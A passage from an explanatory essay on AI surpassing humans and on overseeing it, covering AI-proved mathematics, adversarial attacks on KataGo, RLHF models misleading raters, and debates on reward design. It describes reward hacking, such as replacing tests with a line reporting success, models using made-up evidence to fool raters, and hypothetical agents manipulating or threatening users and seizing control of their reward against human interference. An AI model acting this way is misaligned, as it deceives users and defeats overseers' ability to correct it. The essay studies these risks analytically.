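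The dispute also matters less to the premise than it may seem. A program that plays random legal moves would play a perfect game of Go given unlimited attempts, so even AlphaGo Zero's best play was already possible for its untrained network. Yue and colleagues concede that the same is true of random text. The practical question is whether training can reach answers that would take too many attempts to find by repeated guessing.

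### Mathematics beyond human knowledge

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and that the company released 706 significant results at once in October. Navier–Stokes is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

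On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

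The second premise therefore holds for mathematics in at least one sense, because AI systems have gone beyond what people knew. This does not settle how much they owed to people. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he set the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, but Claude found a way to adapt it to whole numbers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics.

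Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, recognized many of the ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), that people had "toyed with" much of it without putting it together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. That proof may not have been beyond people, since Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a rival proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

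Most of the systems in this section began with a large amount of human material:

| System | What people supplied | What checked the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | The rules of each game | The rules |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 formal proofs | A proof checker |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text for the base model, and problems with answers | Known answers |
| *Absolute Zero* | Text and code for the base model, and one trivial program | Running the code |
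| Self-Guided Self-Play | A model trained to write proofs, 3,323 theorems and the Guide's instructions | Lean |
| Claude, for the Riemann hypothesis | Text, Mathlib and a mathematician's direction | Lean |

Only AlphaZero learned without human examples. A system can evidently learn from people first and then surpass them, as long as something other than human opinion checks its answers. Silver and Sutton's ceiling applies to systems that rely only on imitation and ratings, not to every system that starts with human data. The new proofs don't support Ineffable Intelligence's more radical plan to do without human data, because Claude had read a great deal of mathematics. They also don't show how much of Claude's skill came from reading and how much from practice.

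### Where feedback is slow, costly or disputed

Lean's users could check 17 million lines of proof in about a day, but nobody can speed up a drug trial that much. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same problem, but a company cannot launch one product eight times into the same market. A surgical robot could not learn on patients the way the Solver learned in Lean, where it could fail millions of times and use up only computing power.

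Simulators can supply more attempts at less cost. Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements from a simulator to train a science agent to find stronger materials. The agent would then learn about the simulated material, including any errors in the simulation. Sutton thinks the world is far more complex than any simulator, which implies that such an agent would have to keep learning from real materials.

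Inventing problems is also harder where no standard checker exists. In Lean, the Conjecturer only has to write a theorem, but Bailey and colleagues point out that for a robot it would have to produce a goal, an environment to practise in and a reward. An error in any of these could teach the wrong skill. The researchers hope perfect checks will be unnecessary, since people often learn from problems they set themselves even when they judge the answers imperfectly. Imperfect checks may be enough where there is a right answer to approximate. It is less clear how a system would practise writing a fair divorce settlement, since the two sides may disagree for years about whether it was fair.

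Skill learned where feedback is quick might still carry over to other fields. Zhao's model improved at mathematics by practising on code, and a system that had mastered both might become a better medical researcher without running any trials. But mathematics and programming have a lot in common, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even a system with excellent ideas for new drugs would need trials to find out which ones worked.

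## What people can judge in work they could not have produced

The third premise is that people cannot reliably judge a system's work by looking at it once the system is more skilled than they are. This is not obvious, because people often judge work they could not have done. A diner who can't cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can easily check that 83 × 97 does.

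Checking whether a proposed answer is right is often easier than finding one, but not always. One failing input is enough to show that a program has a fault, whereas showing that it has none means accounting for every possible input. Some proposals for supervising AI assume that checking is easier, as Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*.

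### Four kinds of task

What checking involves depends on the task:

| How people can check an answer | Example | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By machine | A formal proof | Computing time |
| By waiting for the outcome | A move in Go | The rest of the game |
| Slowly, by experts | A drug candidate | Years of trials and review |
| By no known means | A long-term economic policy | Unknown |

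Mathematicians could accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it. They still had to confirm that the theorem in the file was the one they meant, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

A chemist can't tell from a molecule's structure whether it will help patients. Researchers have to test it in cells, animals and then people, and specialists have to decide whether the benefits outweigh the side effects. The process usually gives an answer in the end, though some rare harms appear only after thousands of patients have taken the drug.

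Suppose an AI system recommends a pension reform to raise living standards over forty years. Nobody can observe the same country over those years both with and without the reform. Economists still disagree about policies that governments adopted decades ago, and voters disagree about how to weigh a pensioner's income against a young worker's taxes.

The third premise matters little for formal proofs, because nobody has to judge them by looking. It matters most for drugs and economic policy. A task can also become easier to check over time. For example, referees once spent months on a long proof that a computer can now check in a day if someone writes it in Lean.

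### Move 37 without a result

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is the best-known case of experts misjudging superior work. The commentators doubted the move, and AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) says the move also surprised Lee, and treats it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

The win is limited evidence that the move was good. AlphaGo won four of the five games in the match, so it would probably have won this one with an ordinary move too. A proper test would be to play on from the same position many times, with and without the move. Strong Go programs can run that test, but nobody can replay a pension reform many times from the same starting conditions.

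Suppose the game had stopped for good at move 37. The commentators would have had only the board, their own knowledge of Go and AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning. The move looked like a mistake given everything they knew. The best reason to trust AlphaGo's estimate over their own judgement would have been its record in finished games, but an adviser on forty-year policies has no such record.

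Relying on a system's track record is also risky. A commentator who decided after move 37 to always trust AlphaGo's judgment would accept its blunders too, since a blunder and a brilliant move can look equally strange. Learning what the system knows and then judging the move on its merits would be safer.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's chess knowledge to four grandmasters. The final version of their study is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025).

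AlphaZero's network converts each chess position into thousands of internal numbers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that many patterns in these numbers correspond to human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have. They assumed that a concept can be written as a set of weights, v, for these numbers, and that the weighted sum is higher when the concept is present.

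To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for weights satisfying

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. If a plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured solutions in which most weights were zero, to keep each concept simple.

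This produced many candidates, some of them familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Concepts from such positions were probably ones that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
- They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving it. They kept the concept only if practising on some of these positions helped with others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
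- They kept concepts that fitted the network's internal patterns for AlphaZero's games better than those for human games, which removed another 27.1% of what was left.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world title holders. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

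All four improved, with scores rising from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% after it. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. According to the first version of the study, in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

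In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a black pawn could advance and attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

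The study had four players and no untaught group for comparison, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the teaching may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves. Even so, the study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a self-taught system has discovered. We can't tell from it how much, because the researchers deliberately chose teachable concepts.

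The study also didn't test whether the grandmasters could check AlphaZero's work. Nobody asked them to spot positions where it was wrong, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so they were learning to agree with it.

### Gross errors in superhuman play

Superhuman programs make mistakes, some of which a beginner would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They adapted AlphaZero's method so that the opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network.

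The researchers first trained an opponent that exploited the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count dead stones until someone captures them. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass before capturing such stones, and won 99.9% of its games. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new opponent. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

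This opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. But it played such poor Go that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

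KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each. The table gives the opponents' results when the defended program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | Games won by the new opponent |
| --- | --- |
| Ring positions added to KataGo's training (version of May 2024) | 56% |
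| Nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other | 42% |
| A new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The extra training helped. KataGo quickly learned to beat any fixed opponent almost every time, and some of the new opponents succeeded only when it ran few simulations per move. One of them won 81% of its games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move but 4% when it ran 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. So far, though, slightly different rings have fooled programs trained on many others.

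Go players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. Even that much use could miss them if they rarely came up. Suppose a fatal ring appeared in one ordinary game in 100,000. Someone who tested the program in 10,000 games would have about a 90% chance of never seeing one and concluding that the program was almost unbeatable. But an opponent who knew the trick could create a ring in nearly every game. A high average level of play is therefore weak evidence of how bad the worst errors are or how easily someone could trigger them.

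These errors also count against a strong version of the third premise. People can easily see the mistake when a program lets a huge group of stones die, even if it beats them in every normal game. But they noticed this weakness only after another program found positions that exposed it.

### How raters misjudge language models

Developers often have no score that shows whether a language model's answer is right, so they ask people to rate it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' judgments of a model's answers with whether the answers were correct, both before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

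In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers trained the reading models using predicted human ratings. They had too few ratings to do this for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing two very simple tests, which imitated how raters checked code.

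After training, raters approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The raters had become much worse at spotting wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
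| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters misjudged 58.5% of all answers from the version of the model trained on ratings of the reading task, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The raters' comments help to explain this. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often muddled or contradictory, but afterwards they were consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters had to rely on a handful of tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test the rater wrote but failed almost three quarters of the full set.

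The process that rewarded the model approved answers that looked right, so training favoured looking right, even though nobody had trained the model to deceive. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the model got more answers right and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

The experiment used small models, with seven billion parameters, and hurried raters. Groups of people who had read the passages without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so the task was within human ability. The experiment showed a failure of quick judgement, which matters because many of the ratings used in training are quick. It provides less evidence about what careful judges could do.

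In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People discussed each question with an OpenAI model, and the researchers warned them that it was usually but not always right. People also had more time, and spent about seven minutes on each question, including the conversation.

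On their own, people got 55% of the questions right. After talking to the model, they got 71%. The model alone got 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Some people caught its mistakes, often by asking the same thing in different ways until it contradicted itself, but this did not make up for the correct answers they rejected.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This is a simple method related to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Reading both arguments made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people checked longer answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

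Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that part of the gain probably came from people who already knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

Checking also becomes harder to do usefully as models improve. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a judge catches half of its errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. If the judge replaces each rejected answer with the other option, the final accuracy is

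0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9275

or about 93%, which is worse than having no judge. To improve on the model, a judge who catches half its errors must reject fewer than one correct answer in 38. A judge can still be worth having if the errors are serious enough, as when a false alarm costs an hour and a missed error costs a life.

### Dividing the judging among experts

In these experiments, each judge says whether an answer is right. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama propose asking judges only to rule out a wrong answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem is not the heart. If enough specialists each rule out one possibility, their answers can show how often an AI system is right, even if none of them could have solved the cases.

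Suppose every question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist. The researchers pick a specialist at random for each question and ask whether the correct answer is theirs. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer, with every wrong answer equally likely to be ruled out.

Let A be the system's true accuracy and q the share of "no" questions on which the system avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, so there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that it chose the one ruled out. This means that

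1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose a system makes 300 diagnoses, choosing from four options each time, and picks the ruled-out option in 20 of them. Then q is 0.933 and the estimated accuracy is 80%, even though no person has supplied a correct diagnosis.

Each "no" carries little information, so an estimate based on rejections needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) of them to be as precise as one based on n correct answers. That is 3.5 times as many in the example, and 71 times as many with 16 options (K) and a system that is right only 20% of the time (A).

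Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On a set of medical exam questions, rejections alone gave an average estimate of 92.67%, compared with 92.66% from the full set of correct answers. Rejections did much worse on a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, giving an estimate of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from a sample of correct answers. The researchers also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the arrangements it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

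No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rejections from the known answers, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and their fields overlap. The method also needs a fixed list of options that includes the right one. A hospital can often draw up such a list for a diagnosis, and an engineering team can list the components that might have caused a fault. But a government choosing a pension reform has no complete list of options and no specialist who can reliably rule one out.

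Even where the method works, it estimates how often a system is right but doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. KataGo would have scored extremely well on any such measure in ordinary games.

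## Whether human aims can be expressed in a reward measured from the world

If people can't reliably judge a system's work by looking at it, developers can measure its results instead. For example, a health assistant could be trained on its users' resting heart rates, which don't depend on how persuasive its advice sounds. This training would give less reward to the polished wrong answers that fooled the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments. But somebody still has to choose what to measure, and the fourth premise is that such measurements do not fully express what people want.

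Silver and Sutton list costs, sales, exam results, energy use and more than a dozen other quantities that could serve as rewards for an agent. They concede that an agent pursuing just one of these would not seem to let users steer it towards whatever they wanted, so they propose a reward that users can adjust.

### The two-level proposal

In this proposal, a second neural network computes the agent's reward. It takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and measurements from the world, and outputs a single number. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return their exam results. Users also say how satisfied they are, and their answers are used to adjust the network.

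Let φ stand for the settings of the reward network, r_φ for the reward it computes, and π for the agent's policy. The proposal then consists of two problems, one inside the other:

inner problem: π_φ = the policy π that maximises the expected total of r_φ

outer problem: φ* = the settings φ for which π_φ satisfies the user most

In practice, the agent's learning would alternate with updates to its reward. The agent might learn from r_φ for a week, the user would say how the week had gone, and the outer loop would change φ slightly before the next week.

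This approach needs very little feedback from the user. A tracker that reports every minute produces about 131,000 readings in 13 weeks, while a user who gives one rating a week produces 13. The system learns mostly from the readings, and the ratings determine which readings count. Thirteen ratings can't determine thousands of network settings, though, so developers would need to start with a network that already worked fairly well, perhaps one trained on data from earlier users.

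Silver described the hoped-for result on DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, in a passage that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Silver discussed a well-known thought experiment in which a system told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world with them. He imagined a system with the overall goal of human well-being that understood people's signals of distress and happiness. Once the paperclips began to upset people, it would switch to a different combination of measurements. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

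### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way its designer did not want. Byrnes mentions a boat in the racing game Coast Runners that collected points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. A coding system can similarly replace its program's tests with a line that always reports success.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Step counts are a reasonable guide to fitness among people who have no reason to inflate them. An agent that earns reward for steps has such a reason, and the better it is at searching, the more likely it is to find a way to inflate the count. If one plan in 1,000 fools the tracker, an agent that considers 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that does, while an agent that considers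 10,000 will almost certainly find one.

Experts often get rewards wrong even for a fairly well-defined task. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to the rewards in published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes one cause of such errors. The true measure of a task may be 1 for success and 0 for failure, which gives a learner little information. Designers therefore replace it with a more frequent reward and keep changing that reward until the system seems to do well.

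### The fitness assistant in numbers

Suppose a user walks 5,000 steps a day, sleeps six and a half hours and has a resting heart rate of 70. She asks the health assistant to make her fitter, and the reward network begins with this formula:

r = 1 × (extra steps a day, in thousands) + 2 × (extra hours of sleep) + 0.5 × (fall in resting heart rate)

The assistant considers three plans. The exercise plan adds 4,000 steps and half an hour of sleep, and lowers her heart rate by 6 beats a minute. The tracker plan makes her wristband so sensitive that it counts typing as walking, which adds 15,000 recorded steps and changes nothing else. The medicine plan has her ask a doctor for beta blockers and sleeping pills, which lower her heart rate by 15 beats a minute and add an hour of sleep but leave her no fitter.

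| Plan | Score at first | Score after feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise | 8 | 7.8 |
| Tracker | 15 | 3 |
| Medicine | 9.5 | 17 |

At first the tracker plan scores highest. After a few weeks the user complains that the step count is nonsense and that she still gets out of breath on the stairs, so the outer loop cuts the weight on steps to 0.2 and raises the weight on heart rate to 1. The exercise plan now scores much higher than the tracker plan. This is the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind, but the medicine plan scores higher than both.

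No further change to the weights can fix this. Call the weights on steps, sleep and heart rate a, b and c, none of them negative. The exercise plan beats the tracker plan only if

0.5b + 6c > 11a

and it beats the medicine plan only if

4a > 0.5b + 9c

Together these would require 4a to be greater than 11a, which is impossible.

A neural network can do more than change weights. For example, it could ignore steps beyond 9,000 a day, so that the tracker plan earned credit for only 4,000 extra steps. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the exercise plan, which is best for the user, would then score 18.5, compared with 16 for the medicine plan and 12 for the tracker plan. But the assistant could combine the tracker and medicine plans, which would score 28, more than the exercise plan.

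Developers could block that too, by counting steps only when her pulse rises or by giving the network her prescriptions. Each repair deals only with plans that somebody has already thought of. Inverse reward design, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops further, tries to rely less on such foresight. The system treats the designer's formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, and works out when to trust it. An assistant built this way might infer that the designer had ordinary walking in mind, so a reading of 20,000 steps with no change in heart rate is weak evidence of success. It could then choose a safer plan or ask the user. The method still depends on good assumptions about how designers choose their formulas.

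### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes works full-time on aligning the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton want to build, and he agrees that such agents are probably the future of AI. But he thinks their plan would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

His examples involve agents far more capable than a wristband app. One such agent could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, drug her so that she slept longer, or threaten to kill her unless she exercised. An agent asked to teach someone Spanish over five years could steal money in case it proved useful, or bribe the examiner. A human tutor would avoid these things without being told, but the reward includes only what its designers put in it.

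The outer loop doesn't reassure him. He pictures a "good" button and a "bad" button that train a small learner to set the weights on the 100 measurements that make up the reward. If every possible reward in this "100-dimensional snake pit", as he calls it, leads to dangerous behaviour when a capable agent pursues it, choosing cleverly between them achieves nothing.

The fitness example is a small version of this, since no set of weights made the exercise plan best. Byrnes argues from examples and offers to show how an agent could game any reward that Silver writes down, but he does not prove that every adjustable reward is unsafe. He also says he is unsure that he has understood the design. Silver and Sutton describe a network that takes in conversations with the user as well as measurements. Such a network could learn to give threats a very low reward, however many steps they produced.

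A better network would do less to answer his objection about feedback. The user's satisfaction reaches the agent as a signal, such as a button press or a tone of voice. The agent can improve that signal by serving the user well, but also by flattering, misleading or frightening her. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that one may view the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, which it maximises by constructing other rewards to pursue. An agent built that way would gain directly from manipulating the user.

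Developers could instead make the outer loop a separate program that the agent never takes into account. That would remove the agent's direct incentive to manipulate, but selection could still produce manipulation. Suppose the user rates the exercise plan 7 out of 10, but gives an 8 when a version of the assistant shows her encouraging charts just before asking for a rating. The outer loop will favour the settings that led to the charts, because it selects settings using only the ratings.

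### Can people keep revising the target?

Silver and Sutton reply that people have long dealt with bad targets by changing them. If a hospital manager learns that staff are keeping patients in ambulances to delay the start of the waiting-time clock, the manager can start the clock when the ambulance arrives. The staff may object, but most of them also want the patients to get well, and they can't easily stop the manager from changing the rule. An artificial agent might not care whether the patients get well, and it might be able to stop the change.

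Byrnes accepts that developers can now train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. He expects this to remain effective and profitable for quite a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to prepare for its developers' intervention as it would for any other obstacle, so the value of revising the reward depends on whether people notice the problem before then.

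A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied more hopefully that reward hacking may limit capability as well as safety. AlphaZero could improve so far because nobody can fake a win at chess. A system rewarded for research papers that merely look good would learn to write convincing papers about ideas that don't work, and would stop getting better at research. On this view, developers cannot build extremely capable systems for open-ended work until they largely solve reward hacking, and they could then use the same tools for alignment.

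Byrnes answered that a reward button would be enough to train a capable agent. People could ask the agent to earn a billion dollars and press the button only after the money had been in the bank for some time and they had checked where it came from. They wouldn't need to understand the agent's methods, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn from rare, late rewards, but he thinks any generally intelligent system will be able to. It would then do excellent work until it could seize the button. He does not think the button would work for research on alignment itself, because wrong arguments in that field often convince people, so the agent would learn to make convincing arguments whether or not they were correct.

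The commenter objected that waiting for people to check everything would throw away most of the benefit of automation. That loss would be real, and it gives developers a commercial reason to build rewards that are hard to game. But this reason applies mainly to failures that customers notice. A fitness company will lose users if its app counts typing as walking. It has much less reason to fix an app that makes people fitter but also more anxious about food, or one that serves its users well but harms other people. Solving reward hacking well enough to sell a product is therefore likely to solve only part of the alignment problem.

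In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether the threat comes from AI systems or is something people project onto them, since the systems "don't even exist yet". According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference in Shanghai in September 2025 that fear of AI is exaggerated and is stoked by organisations and people who benefit from it. Byrnes points out that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself predicts how future systems will behave by reasoning about their algorithms. That seems a fair answer. Whether an agent could game an adjustable reward does not depend on people's motives for worrying about AI, though those motives may well be bad.

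### Taking control of the reward itself

All these examples involve an imperfect measure. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent could go wrong even with a perfect measure.

Michael Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast episode. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to work out for itself what raises the reward. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

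- Box hypothesis: the reward is the number on the box.
- Camera hypothesis: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the two. Its reward becomes 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. The agent can then get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees for as long as possible. People would try to stop this, so a good long-term plan for the agent includes preventing them from interfering.

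One of the podcast's hosts asked whether developers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The camera hypothesis would then become "the reward is the number that the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button" and fit the evidence as well as before. He thinks developers might still be able to make the hypothesis so complicated that an agent would ignore it, and would like to see research on this.

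In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument and defends each one.

| What the argument assumes about the agent | A case where it may fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | The agent pursues something other than reward |
| 2. It plans rationally and understands the value of testing hypotheses | Developers make it very pessimistic about the unknown, or keep it close to imitating people |
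| 3. It does not dismiss the camera hypothesis in advance | It has only ever encountered chess boards |
| 4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. It has some possible way to take control of its reward | Developers seal it in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| 6. It can outwit people who try to stop it | It is no more capable than they are |

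A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the box shows 0.8 every day, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000, and testing it would cost one day's reward. If the hypothesis is true, controlling the camera will bring in an extra 0.2 a day. Over H days, the expected gain from testing is

0.001 × 0.2 × H

This exceeds the loss of 0.8 only if H is more than 4,000 days, or about eleven years. An agent that cares only about the next five days won't bother. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1 in 10 chance, the threshold falls to 40 days. The danger therefore grows with how far ahead an agent plans and how much it knows about cameras and computers. Cohen expects agents that do useful work in the real world to know a lot about both.

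The first assumption has attracted the most criticism. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, argues that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what it should be trying to achieve, and so has to pursue the score deliberately. This argument is persuasive for agents that must learn new goals quickly, but less so for an agent that already has a fixed aim and uses the score only to learn how to reach it. Experiments are needed to find out which kind training produces.

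Byrnes identifies a similar danger without assuming that the agent wants the reward signal itself. He thinks an agent rewarded when somebody presses a button will probably come to want the button pressed. It may know that it could trigger the reward by short-circuiting the wiring and not want to, just as a person can understand how cocaine works and not want any. But it will still have a reason to take the button from its owner.

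Cohen judged that there was no more than a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent would break at least one of the six assumptions without its builders trying to make it do so. The argument concerns idealised agents much more capable than people, and Cohen allowed that these might be as much as 80 years away, though he thought this unlikely. The argument is useful in practice partly because developers could build most of the exceptions in the right-hand column of the table.

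### Which rewards the objections apply to

Sutton has long held that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single number. Even if such a number exists for a person's health, developers have to estimate it from readings that an agent can sometimes improve without improving the person's health. The same objection applies to any reward measured from the world for an open-ended aim.

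The snake pit objection is narrower, because it counts heavily against a weighted sum of a fixed list of readings but less against a network that can recognise new kinds of cheating. One option for such a network is a language model that computes the reward, since language models have learned a lot about what people object to. But a language model can be wrong or misled, as human raters can, and it depends on human data, which Ineffable Intelligence hopes to do without.

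Manipulated feedback is a problem for every reward that depends on people's approval, including those used in RLHF. Under the two-level proposal, users give ratings after they have seen some of the results, which should correct many of the mistakes that raters make when they judge advice in advance. But the system can also have more opportunity to sway users, since a health assistant may have months of daily contact with someone who has come to rely on it, while a chatbot trained on single answers has only one message.

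Cohen's argument applies to the widest range of rewards, including perfect ones, as long as the reward reaches the agent through a physical channel and the agent plans far ahead. Developers could escape the argument by rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Silver and Sutton can't easily do this, because they want agents that accept short-term losses to reach goals months or years away.

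The fourth premise is therefore well supported if it refers to the rewards proposed so far for open-ended aims, but much less so if it means that no adequate reward can exist. Byrnes himself thinks one probably does, since people can do great science and are sometimes kind.

### A field of reward function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for researchers to look for such a reward. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and that the rest covers how to maximise it. He says neuroscientists interested in AI likewise neglect the innate drives that serve as a reward in the brain.

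He illustrates the difficulty with lying. A penalty for lying seems sensible, but in practice it is a penalty for getting caught, because the reward can only respond to lies that somebody detects. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from each lie and loses 10 when a lie is detected, and people detect one lie in 20. Lying then earns 0.5 points on average. Raising the penalty to 30 would make lying a net loss, until the agent learned to get caught only one time in 40.

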